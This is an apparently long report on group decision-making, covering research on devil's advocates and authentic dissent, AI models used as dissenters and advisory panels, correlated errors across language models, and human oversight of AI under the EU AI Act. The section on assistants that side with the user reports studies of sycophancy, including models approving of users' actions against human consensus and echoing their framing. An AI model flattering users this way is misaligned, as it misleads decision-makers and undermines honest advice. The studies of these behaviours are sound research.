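Fjermestad points out that real leaders took part in the case studies but not in the experiments. A counter-plan may help more when executives build it from their own knowledge of the business than when students read one written by a researcher. The case studies may also make dialectical inquiry look more effective than it is, because nobody can say how the same company would have decided without it.

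### Real dissenters

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that a person playing a part could replace one who really disagrees. She describes her two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four decided how much compensation to award an injured person. They sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, so the researchers could write the messages that seemed to come from the other members. Every participant favoured a low award and saw that two others agreed. In some groups, the fourth member argued for a high award and seemed to mean it. In others, the fourth member made the same arguments after the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

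When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced the real dissenter considered both sides in a balanced way. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the low award they already favoured, so the exercise seems to have helped them convince themselves they were right.

The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared an authentic dissenter with three versions of a devil's advocate, all making the same arguments. The experimenter asked the advocate to play the role, and participants either didn't know what she believed, knew that she privately agreed with the majority, or knew that she believed what she was arguing. After eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, participants listed as many solutions as they could. Those who had heard the authentic dissenter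 produced more and better solutions than those in any of the devil's advocate conditions, and the advocate's own beliefs made no difference.

The scripts made the comparison fair, but they also prevented a real argument, in which a good devil's advocate might notice that the others had dodged a question and ask it again. Participants also listed thoughts and solutions instead of making a decision that could turn out right or wrong.

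Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested how strongly groups seek information that favours the option they already prefer. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members initially preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement reduced the bias more than a devil's advocate did. The groups' confidence helped explain the result, which makes sense because people who are sure they are right see little reason to look for opposing evidence.

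A more balanced search doesn't guarantee a better decision. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested decisions directly by having groups of three students choose between four pilots for an airline. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. But the researchers gave each student only six of the ten facts about each pilot. Every student saw three strengths and three weaknesses for the best candidate, and four strengths and two weaknesses for each of the others. The group could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members knew.

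The students first chose individually, and the researchers used those choices to form the groups. The results cover 135 groups, and in 19 of them every member had all the information.

| Members' first choices | Groups | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, but all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
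| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 100% |

The second row is the most surprising because it suggests that a dissenter can help even if she is wrong. Groups that disagreed at the start talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. One group that agreed mentioned no information at all. Its members found that they all preferred the same candidate and chose that one.

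This result is less certain than it looks in the table. Only two of the 28 agreeing groups succeeded, and if one more had, the difference from the second row would no longer be statistically significant. The benefit of having someone who prefers the right answer is much clearer. But the researchers could not assign that preference at random, so some of those dissenters may also have been better at judging candidates or at arguing.

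Assigned and real dissent can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey (2008), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied escalation, the tendency to keep investing in a course of action that is losing money. They asked people how they would divide money between two options, then formed groups of three that agreed or disagreed. In some groups, one member also played devil's advocate. Escalation fell over several decisions in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. This may be because the formal role gave the dissenter's doubts a regular place in the discussion, so the majority couldn't move on without addressing them. It would make sense to use both kinds of dissent in a company that has bought a rival and must decide every year whether to put in more money.

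### Why an assigned objection can strengthen the first view

Nemeth's explanation is that people treat an argument with a devil's advocate differently because they know she is playing a part, even when her words match her beliefs. They can't change her mind, and they don't see the courage that real dissent takes. Arguing with a real opponent makes them consider that they might be wrong.

Real dissenters are also more informative because they object selectively. Suppose that 20 of every 100 acquisition proposals are bad, and that the finance director objects to 12 of the bad ones and 8 of the good ones. When he objects, the chance that a proposal is bad rises from 20% to 60%, and when he doesn't, it falls to 10%. A devil's advocate has to object to all 100, so the board learns nothing from the fact that she objects. Only her arguments can change its view, and a director who can answer them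 all may leave more confident than before.

This can't fully explain Nemeth's results. In one version of her second experiment, everyone knew that the devil's advocate really believed what she was arguing, but she still didn't help them find more solutions. Once an experimenter or a chief executive has asked for the objections, people may treat hearing them as a step to complete.

### Why the two sets of results differ

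Research on organised conflict seems to recommend devil's advocates, while Nemeth's seems to reject them. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sets of experiments compared devil's advocates with different things. Suppose a group's decision would score 50 points if an expert's proposal went unchallenged, 60 if a devil's advocate challenged it and 70 if a real dissenter did. A researcher who compared the devil's advocate with no challenge would correctly report a 10-point improvement, while one who compared the devil's advocate with the real dissenter would correctly report a 10-point shortfall.

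The experiments also measured different things. Schweiger and colleagues judged the quality of strategic decisions, Nemeth and colleagues counted and rated solutions, and Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey looked at what information people sought. A devil's advocate could help a group reject a weak plan without helping it think of a better one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also suggest that part of the benefit of these techniques may come from the orderly procedure they impose rather than from the dissent. If so, a board without a devil's advocate might still benefit from a strict agenda that sets aside an hour for the risks.

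In Nemeth's first experiment, a devil's advocate made people defend their first view more than an authentic dissenter did, but the managers in Schweiger and colleagues' study said that organised conflict had made them re-examine their assumptions. The difference may be because the managers debated live and had to produce a plan. They were also describing their own thinking, and people may overestimate how much they reconsidered after a long debate.

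### When nobody in the room disagrees

A chief executive should first find out whether the agreement is real. She can keep her own view to herself, collect first judgments privately, and ask the most junior person to speak before the finance director. She can also talk to people alone, as several of the agency heads did. If someone has doubts, she has a real dissenter and doesn't need to appoint a devil's advocate. She should give that person time and staff to develop the argument, which is a small version of what George proposed.

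If everyone really does agree, the evidence favours looking outside the group for someone who disagrees. The Catholic Church abolished the office of devil's advocate in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church decided his criticism was irrelevant, but Nemeth thinks he probably improved the scrutiny anyway. The pump maker could invite a former executive of the rival who believes the rival's factories are worn out. It should avoid someone who opposes every acquisition, because that person, like a devil's advocate, would object whatever the facts.

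When a company can't find such a person, or can't tell an outsider about a secret bid, the next best choice is probably a serious written case against the purchase. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Schlitz about Finchwood Capital, an investment firm that prepares such a case after it has decided to buy a stock. Someone spends several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong, then answers questions about them. Nemeth considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a firm can get without a dissenter, but nobody has tested it against a real one. Someone at the pump maker could add a counter-plan for the $400 million, so that the board has an alternative if the criticism persuades it.

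An ordinary devil's advocate is a weaker choice, though probably still better than approving an expert's or an AI's proposal with no criticism. But the board may mistake ten minutes of staged objections for a real check. If no argument from the advocate could stop the purchase, the board is still rubber-stamping it.

All of these methods take time and use up some goodwill, so a chief executive should keep them for decisions that are large or hard to reverse. She should also set a date for the decision before the argument starts, or a determined opponent could delay it indefinitely. If neither the outsider nor the written case has revealed a serious problem by then, she should go ahead with the purchase, even though everyone still agrees with her.

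## AI systems as dissenters and panels of AI advisers

The pump maker may not be able to tell an outside critic about a secret bid, but it can give the files to a second AI system. That system could write the case against the purchase in minutes, and it has no career to risk by annoying the chief executive. She could also consult five systems instead of one. Whether she gets real disagreement depends on how people react to an AI's objections and whether the second AI would have reached a different answer without being told to.

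### An AI that argues against the AI

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, ran the first experiment of this kind. They asked 350 people, in 120 small groups, to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction alone, then saw the prediction of an algorithm called RiskComp. The group then discussed the case in a chat and voted. The researchers had deliberately excluded Black defendants with few earlier offences from RiskComp's training data. In the experiment, RiskComp was right on 37.5% of the cases involving such defendants and 62.5% of the others.

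In most groups, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 joined the chat as a devil's advocate, arguing against either the majority's first view or RiskComp's prediction. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout, replying whenever someone defended the position it had to attack.

Of these four versions, only the one that took part throughout and argued against RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which for yes-or-no decisions is at most about seven percentage points. It could be luck, because with four versions compared against one control group, there was roughly a one-in-six chance that at least one would look significant even if none worked.

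None of the versions significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong. The gain came mainly from the kinds of cases RiskComp had seen in training, so the devil's advocate gave no reliable help with the defendants for whom groups most needed a warning. GPT-3.5 had RiskComp's predictions but no information about what was missing from RiskComp's training data. A second AI at the pump maker would have a similar problem if it received the first one's recommendation without a list of the files behind it.

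People didn't enjoy the version that worked. They talked longer than groups without a devil's advocate, but rated their own performance and their teammates' contributions lower than people in any other condition did. As with the forcing steps, user satisfaction is a poor guide to which version a company should choose. Some participants also began to ignore GPT-3.5 when it repeated itself, though a model from late 2026 would repeat itself much less.

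Later experiments gave the AI a broader role. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. As in the experiment with airline pilots, each person knew only some of the facts, and the group had to combine them. GPT-5 followed the chat without knowing which candidate was best, and stepped in when a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or a devil's advocate's objection seemed likely to help. All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without GPT-5, 26 of the 46 where it wrote to everyone, and 26 of the 46 where it wrote to each member privately.

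This is a large improvement, but nobody can say how much of it came from the objections, because the groups also received summaries and nudges. A group also counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to vote unanimously. Part of the gain may therefore have come from helping members agree, even though the tool was partly meant to interrupt agreement.

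Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had less success in a larger experiment with 281 groups. Their AI facilitator, GPT-4o, encouraged everyone to share what they knew and kept track of the pros and cons, but wasn't told to play devil's advocate. Groups shared more information but didn't make significantly better decisions. The lack of that instruction might explain why the result differed from Córdova and colleagues', but so might the older model, the larger groups or the different task.

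### Speaking for a junior member

Sometimes a group already has a dissenter who is afraid to speak. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested whether an AI could help such a person. They put 96 people into 24 groups of four. In each group, three people played senior managers and one played a junior whose bonus supposedly depended on the seniors. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe choice and the junior towards a bold one.

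Each group held one discussion without AI and another with one of two AI tools. One tool posted its own counterarguments at intervals. The other did the same, but it also rephrased any private messages the junior sent it and posted them as its own. The seniors didn't know the junior could send these messages, so they couldn't tell whether an objection came from the AI or the junior.

An earlier draft, *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, gives the juniors' average ratings on a seven-point scale. Psychological safety here means how safe they felt disagreeing.

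| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The AI's own counterarguments made the atmosphere more open and left juniors more satisfied, though they felt no safer. One junior said it helped not to be the only one who stood out. The relay led juniors to write somewhat more, but made them feel less safe and more excluded. The seniors' comments, such as "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," suggest why. When the group ignored a point the AI had relayed, the junior saw her own point ignored and could hardly defend it without revealing that it was hers.

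The relay made a real dissenter look like an assigned one, whose objections people tend to discount. It also hid who was objecting, which can be the most informative part of an objection. If the pump maker's head of operations thinks the rival's factories are worn out, the board should know that the warning comes from someone who has run factories. If he is afraid to say so himself, the company secretary could pass on the warning without naming him and still vouch for his experience.

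The size of these effects is uncertain because there were only 24 juniors, divided between the two tools, and all of them were role-playing. In any case, about 80% of the groups' final decisions matched the seniors' preference.

### How people read a panel

Several AI advisers might be harder to dismiss than one. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested panels of AI advisers with 348 people. Each person made 50 predictions about strangers, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, would reoffend, or would want a second date. They first predicted alone, then read the advice and could change their answer. The advisers were simple decision trees drawn from one statistical model, with explanations written by GPT-4o. Each tree was right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for people's first answers.

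With three advisers instead of one, average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. Accuracy on the reoffending task did not rise significantly. Five advisers did not significantly improve accuracy over one adviser on any task. Giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational style made no difference to accuracy.

People paid close attention to whether the panel was unanimous. The table shows how they responded when their first answer conflicted with the majority of a three-adviser panel.

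| Task | Switched when the majority was right: 3–0 panel | Same, 2–1 panel | Kept their answer when the majority was wrong: 3–0 panel | Same, 2–1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting adviser made people much more likely to resist a wrong majority, but also much less likely to accept a right one. When people initially disagreed with the majority, they ended up right about half the time, whether the panel was unanimous or split. The dissent made them more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad.

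Decision-makers still have reason to be cautious about a split panel. If advisers err independently and each is right 70% of the time, the chance that the majority is right depends only on its margin, because opposing votes cancel out. A 2–1 or 3–2 majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser. A 3–0 or 4–1 majority is right 93% of the time, and a 5–0 majority almost 99%.

By that standard, people overreacted to a lone dissenter. With five advisers on the reoffending task, people who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 67% of the time when the vote was 5–0, 38% when it was 4–1 and 21% when it was 3–2. On all three tasks, people were no more accurate after reading 3–2 advice than before. A chief executive whose AI advisers split 3–2 on an acquisition would do better to find out which assumption they disagree about than to count the votes.

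### When several AIs make the same mistake

These percentages are too optimistic if the advisers share errors. Suppose that half the time, three AIs all give the same answer because they rely on the same source, and that otherwise they judge independently. The table shows how often a unanimous panel would then be wrong.

| Accuracy of each AI | Unanimous panel wrong, if all errors are independent | Unanimous panel wrong, if the AIs share an answer half the time |
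|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7% | 24% |
| 95% | 0.015% | 2.7% |

If each AI is 95% accurate and their errors are independent, about one unanimous verdict in 7,000 would be wrong. With shared answers, about one in 37 would be wrong. That is still better than a single AI's one in 20, but a board that treated unanimity as near proof would be badly mistaken.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers and found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. Pairs with shared characteristics did this more, but so did some pairs with no obvious connection. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between them. A second model from a different supplier may therefore make the same errors as the first.

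The study also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. As AI advisers improve, they will make fewer mistakes, but a second AI may catch a smaller fraction of those that remain.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell exactly together. Possible reasons include overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar designs. But some of the correlation would appear with any forecasters, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Three human experts working separately might all miss a sudden collapse in demand for pumps.

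Business leaders have already begun to use AI to check AI output. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, describes research by the company GWI on leaders in the UK. It found that 56% of them had relied on AI output for a major decision and later discovered that it was false or misleading. Some may have started cross-checking only after such a mistake, so the figure doesn't show that cross-checking fails. It also counts leaders who were misled at least once, so it doesn't measure what share of their decisions went wrong.

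Cross-checking should work best for slips, such as a misread clause or a number in the wrong column, because two systems are less likely to make the same slip. It should work less well against a plausible assumption that both systems learned from the same source. The weakest check is to have the same AI rerun its analysis of the same files, which is how some executives in Capgemini's survey responded when an AI contradicted them.

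For the $400 million purchase, the company could use a second AI from a different developer and also give it different information. It could withhold the first AI's memo and supply notes from interviews with the rival's customers instead of the seller's presentation. If both systems still expected the largest customer to stay, their agreement would be stronger evidence. If they disagreed, the company could phone the customer to ask.

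### Assistants that side with the user

An AI may also agree with the chief executive because she is the one asking. Researchers call this *sycophancy* and measure it in different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several, including agreeing with false claims, approving of what a user did in a quarrel, and failing to challenge how a user frames a question. The last of these probably matters most for a leader. If she asks how to make the purchase succeed, the AI may answer well without discussing whether she should buy the rival at all.

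*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested AI models on posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the human consensus was that the writer had behaved badly, the models still approved of the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average. One reason may be that developers use people's ratings to improve their assistants. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites evidence that people can favour an answer that agrees with them even when it is no more truthful.

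Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested how AI advice affected 1,500 people making 30 kinds of decision. On average, the advice moved people away from their first leanings, though most of the experts surveyed beforehand had expected the opposite. The AI flattered people and gave them more arguments for the side they already favoured, but it also told them things they hadn't considered, which apparently explains the shift. The effect was weaker when the researchers made the AI more sycophantic, and participants didn't prefer the more sycophantic versions.

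A somewhat sycophantic AI can therefore still be a useful critic, especially for a chief executive who would otherwise hear only from people who want the deal. But an average may not reflect people who use the AI to get the answer they want, as Krafton's chief executive did with ChatGPT.

Telling the AI to disagree is only a partial remedy, because an objection she asked for, like a devil's advocate's, is not in itself evidence about the deal. She could instead give the AI the same file in two new conversations, presenting the purchase as her own idea in one and as a colleague's in the other, and ask each time whether the company should buy. If the answer depends on whose idea it was, she should give it little weight. Nobody seems to have tested this with executives, but it would take her only a few minutes.

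There may be a slower harm too. In the experiments on human interaction, people who used a sycophantic AI came to find conversations with other people more effortful and less satisfying. A chief executive used to an agreeable AI might lose patience with a finance director who keeps objecting.

### Second opinions that the adviser doesn't know about

A chief executive may also ask her own AI about a recommendation from her finance director or from the company's AI system. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models how this changes the advice she gets. In the model, she starts with her own estimate, hears one from her adviser, and with some probability also consults a personal AI. She then averages the estimates, giving more weight to those she trusts more. The adviser can predict the AI's answer, for example by asking the same AI, but he doesn't know whether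 she will consult it.

Suppose the rival is worth $400 million, and the finance director knows this and wants her to reach the right figure. Her own estimate is also $400 million, her personal AI would estimate $340 million, and she weighs every estimate equally. If he tells her $400 million and she consults the AI, she ends up at $380 million. If he were sure that she would consult it, he could tell her $460 million, and she would end up at $400 million.

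If he thinks the chance is 50%, his best choice is to recommend about $418 million. She then ends up at $409 million if she doesn't consult the AI and $386 million if she does. Both of them want the right answer, but he exaggerates and she gets the wrong figure either way.

An honest adviser would do better if he knew what the decision-maker was going to do. Better still, she could show him the AI's estimate and ask him to explain why his differs. The model leaves this out because it allows the adviser to give her only a number.

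The conclusion changes if the adviser wants her to overpay. His uncertainty then protects her, because no single figure steers her to his target in both cases. With the weights in this example, he misses his target by the most when she consults the AI 60% of the time. In the model, she also takes his figure at face value, whereas an experienced executive might suspect exaggeration and allow for it.

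Liu and Sinchaisri also had 69 people on a university course play city managers and forecast figures such as the number of applications for a grant. When players saw advice from both a company AI and a personal AI, they gave about 35% of the weight in their final forecasts to their own first estimate, 37% to the company AI and 28% to the personal AI. The researchers had written all the advice in advance, so neither adviser was a real AI system.

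In other rounds, players had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's forecast. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code, but in only 25% with a ten-character code, partly because many ran out of time. The codes became longer as the game went on, so boredom may explain some of the fall. Still, 20 of the 69 players did not obtain the forecast in any of these rounds. If a company wants its directors to have a second opinion on a large purchase, it should put one in the board papers instead of expecting each director to get it.

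### Discussing the AI's answer with other people

Colleagues who have seen the same AI advice can also help catch its mistakes. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that was right on 13 of them, or 68%. Students who worked alone with the AI got 69% right. Teams of four with the AI got 75% or 79%, depending on when they saw its advice, and they were less likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. There were only a handful of teams, so their lead over the AI could be due to chance.

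Chiang and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that groups over-relied on AI more often than individuals did. The findings may conflict because the tasks differed. A student who sees why an answer to a puzzle is wrong can show the others, but nobody can show in advance that a defendant won't reoffend. An acquisition raises both kinds of question, since a director can prove to the board that a contract was misread but can only argue that a sales forecast is wrong.

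In Natali and colleagues' experiment, everyone first answered each puzzle alone. Some teams then talked before they saw the AI's advice. Their combined individual answers were right 50% of the time, and their accuracy rose to 58% after they talked and 75% after they saw the advice. The advice improved accuracy more than the discussion did, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that discussion with peers is the more powerful aid.

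The other teams saw the AI's advice right after answering individually and then talked, and they reached 79%. Natali and colleagues suspect that the teams that talked first had become attached to their joint answer. Those teams also had only one minute to consider the AI's advice, while the others had two. The difference between 75% and 79% is too small to show which order is better. But this result gives a board no reason to hold a long discussion before it sees the AI's paper, provided that each director has already written down an independent judgment.

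## Rules, records and protections that make a veto usable

Independent first judgments, real dissenters and a second AI can all give a chief executive reasons to reject a recommendation, but she must also be able to act on them. Many organisations have given someone the right to overrule a machine and then made that right almost impossible to use. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this "fictional human oversight", in which a person signs off on the machine's output but lacks the practical capacity to judge it independently.

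### What a reviewer needs

Anyone who reviews recommendations, from a caseworker to a chief executive, needs time, evidence, expertise, the power to act, protection from blame, and a workable alternative. Most of the documented failures come from the public sector, where outsiders can more easily find out how officials decided. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes several of these failures in its guidance on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025).

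Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why reviewers need enough *time*. From 2016 to 2019 it compared welfare recipients' reported income with their tax records and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees were responsible for reviewing the notices, but managers set volume targets, and many employees let notices through without a proper review. Such targets limit how long anyone can spend on a case, though EDPS treats the failure mainly as a problem of motive, because the employees could have stopped a notice and knew enough to do so.

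IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe, and its providers relied on doctors to catch the mistakes. Doctors often lacked the evidence to do so. According to the EDPS, many also lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of how the system worked to challenge it with confidence. A doctor who sees only the name of a treatment can compare it with her own choice, but she can't find the step where the system went wrong.

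In the Basque Country, the missing condition was *expertise*. Police there used a tool called EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner, and the region later gave it to judges too. Both groups reportedly had too little training to interpret the scores, and some followed them uncritically. A judge can be an expert in law without knowing how much weight to give a risk score, just as a chief executive can know the pump business well and still misread a valuation model.

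In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an advisory group with outside experts, but they had no power to change how it applied the algorithm, and even unlimited time and perfect evidence would not have given them a veto.

Staff at Poland's job centres had the power to overrule an algorithm but no protection from blame. Between 2014 and 2019 the algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Staff could change the category, but some local managers, fearing scrutiny from above, discouraged or prohibited this. Changing a category is riskier for the person deciding than accepting it, because she can blame the algorithm for a mistake only if she accepted its category.

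Organisations can also blame reviewers too much. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that reviewers may become scapegoats for failures that the designers or the organisation caused. An organisation should therefore judge a reviewer on what she could have known and done at the time, both when she approved a recommendation and when she rejected one.

One way to protect her is to agree in advance when she should use the veto. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a veto that institutions could use to block military uses of AI research, with predefined triggers, collective decisions, appeals, and protection against retaliation. The pump maker could borrow the triggers. If the board has already decided that the finance director must stop any purchase whose price depends on an unsigned contract, it is harder to accuse him of being difficult when he does. The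 proposal is untested, and the paper calls for research on real veto decisions.

People so often lack a *workable alternative* that they hardly notice. In *What Do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven companies in which the Israeli government had a large stake. The boards saw only one option on 99% of the issues they discussed. A board can always say no, but it will hesitate if refusing would leave the company with no plan and six months of wasted work. A counter-plan, as in dialectical inquiry, makes it easier to refuse.

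Better working conditions make a veto more effective, but they don't stop a reviewer from using it for the wrong ends. EDPS describes a study in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 professionals with AI recommendations on hiring and lending. The professionals were no more inclined to follow a system designed to be fair than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

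### What European law requires

The European Union has made some of these conditions a legal requirement. Article 14 of its AI Act, the main EU law on AI, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which shows the text as it stood in July 2026, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

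- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- stop it with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

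An AI that advises on acquisitions would not normally count as high-risk. If the pump maker bought the rival, closed a plant and asked an AI which workers to dismiss, Article 14 would cover the advice about the workers but not the advice that led to the closure. Many of the largest decisions executives make with AI therefore fall outside Article 14.

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between two parties. Article 14 requires the *provider*, which develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 names automation bias, but Article 26 doesn't.

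Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore install a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without complying, as long as nobody substantially redesigned it.

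### Can a law make people resist automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, think the Act is wrong to place the duty concerning automation bias on the provider alone. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, training and working environment, which also affect how readily people defer. A provider could comply by adding a warning about automation bias even if the deployer gives each reviewer two hundred cases a day. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer's duties in Article 26 should cover automation bias too. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to issue guidelines on both articles, which would be an obvious place to say so.

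They also object that awareness is a weak goal. People can know about automation bias and still suffer from it, and a lighter workload could reduce it without making anyone more aware. Since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, they would require measures that have been shown to work, and would have the technical standards refer to current research. Ideally, each oversight arrangement would be tested for automation bias, but they expect lawmakers to find this too expensive to require for every high-risk system.

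Enforcement would be difficult because one bad approval doesn't prove automation bias. A careful reviewer can also make a mistake, so an investigator would need to examine many decisions or run an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will probably rely on psychologists to check the records, for example for time stamps that suggest the reviewer wasn't paying attention.

Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision was. Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a job, and an AI selects four men and three women for interview. The women's success rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's fairness test if the minimum is 80%. But a reviewer could reasonably decide that a difference of one person doesn't show unfairness. If she lets the result stand, the records won't show whether she used her judgment or deferred to the AI.

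The Act could also lead people to reject AI advice too often. It mentions the tendency to accept too much advice but not the opposite tendency, so a provider might protect itself by making its system sound doubtful about everything. Needless overrides would then harm the deployer and the people whose cases it decides. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this to keep decisions in human hands, which is defensible, though the Act doesn't explain the choice.

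Data-protection law gives more weight to who decides in practice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a lender's final decision depended decisively on an automated score, even if an employee had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

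EDPS takes a similar position in its guidance, which isn't a legal interpretation. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should supervise the system as if it made the decisions itself. Reviewers should practise on examples of the system's failures. For important decisions, EDPS suggests a second reviewer, who can either check the first reviewer's decision or judge the case without knowing that decision. Judging separately protects better against one reviewer influencing the other, which is also why directors should record their views before they see anyone else's.

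### Does a human reviewer make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made a more fundamental objection in 2022. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They can then do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* cites Green's work to warn that the mere presence of reviewers may create an illusion of control.

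Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), however, argues that research has neglected the design of the overseer's job. The caseworkers in Poland had excessive workloads, unclear guidelines and managers who didn't want overrides, so their record is weak evidence of what they could have done in better conditions. People who know enough can also be useful reviewers. In three of the seven medical studies described earlier, the doctors' vetoes made the final diagnoses more accurate than the AI's.

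But these replies support only tested oversight, which Green would allow too. His argument is also a poor reason to remove the reviewer and keep the algorithm. If a system needs constant correction and people can't correct it, the organisation should fix it or stop using it. EDPS agrees that oversight should add to proper testing, not replace it.

A company can create the same illusion without any law. If the pump maker tells its shareholders that a human approves every AI recommendation, they may assume she would catch a bad one, but the statement would be true even if she spent only ten seconds on each.

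### Boards, ethics committees and a secret court

Some institutions have held vetoes for decades, but outsiders cannot easily tell from their records whether they use the vetoes well.

Corporate boards look passive if we count only their disagreements. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied the minutes of boards at companies with a large government shareholder, and found that they disagreed with the chief executive only 3.3% of the time. But the boards asked for more information or an update on 8% of the issues they discussed, and took their own initiative on 8.1%. Because each meeting covered several issues, the share of meetings in which they did at least one of these things or didn't vote in line with the chief executive was much higher, at 63%. Boards of companies without a large government shareholder may behave differently, and minutes leave out whatever the chief executive and the chair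 settled over the phone beforehand.

Research ethics boards, which Sahoo and colleagues cite as a precedent for their own proposal, have a stronger veto. In the United States, federally funded research on people generally needs approval from such a board, which must include someone who isn't a scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. If the board rejects a study, the institution's leaders can't overrule it. The board can also approve a study on condition that the researchers change it, so it doesn't have to choose between accepting a flawed plan and blocking the research. A count of rejections would therefore miss much of what an ethics board does.

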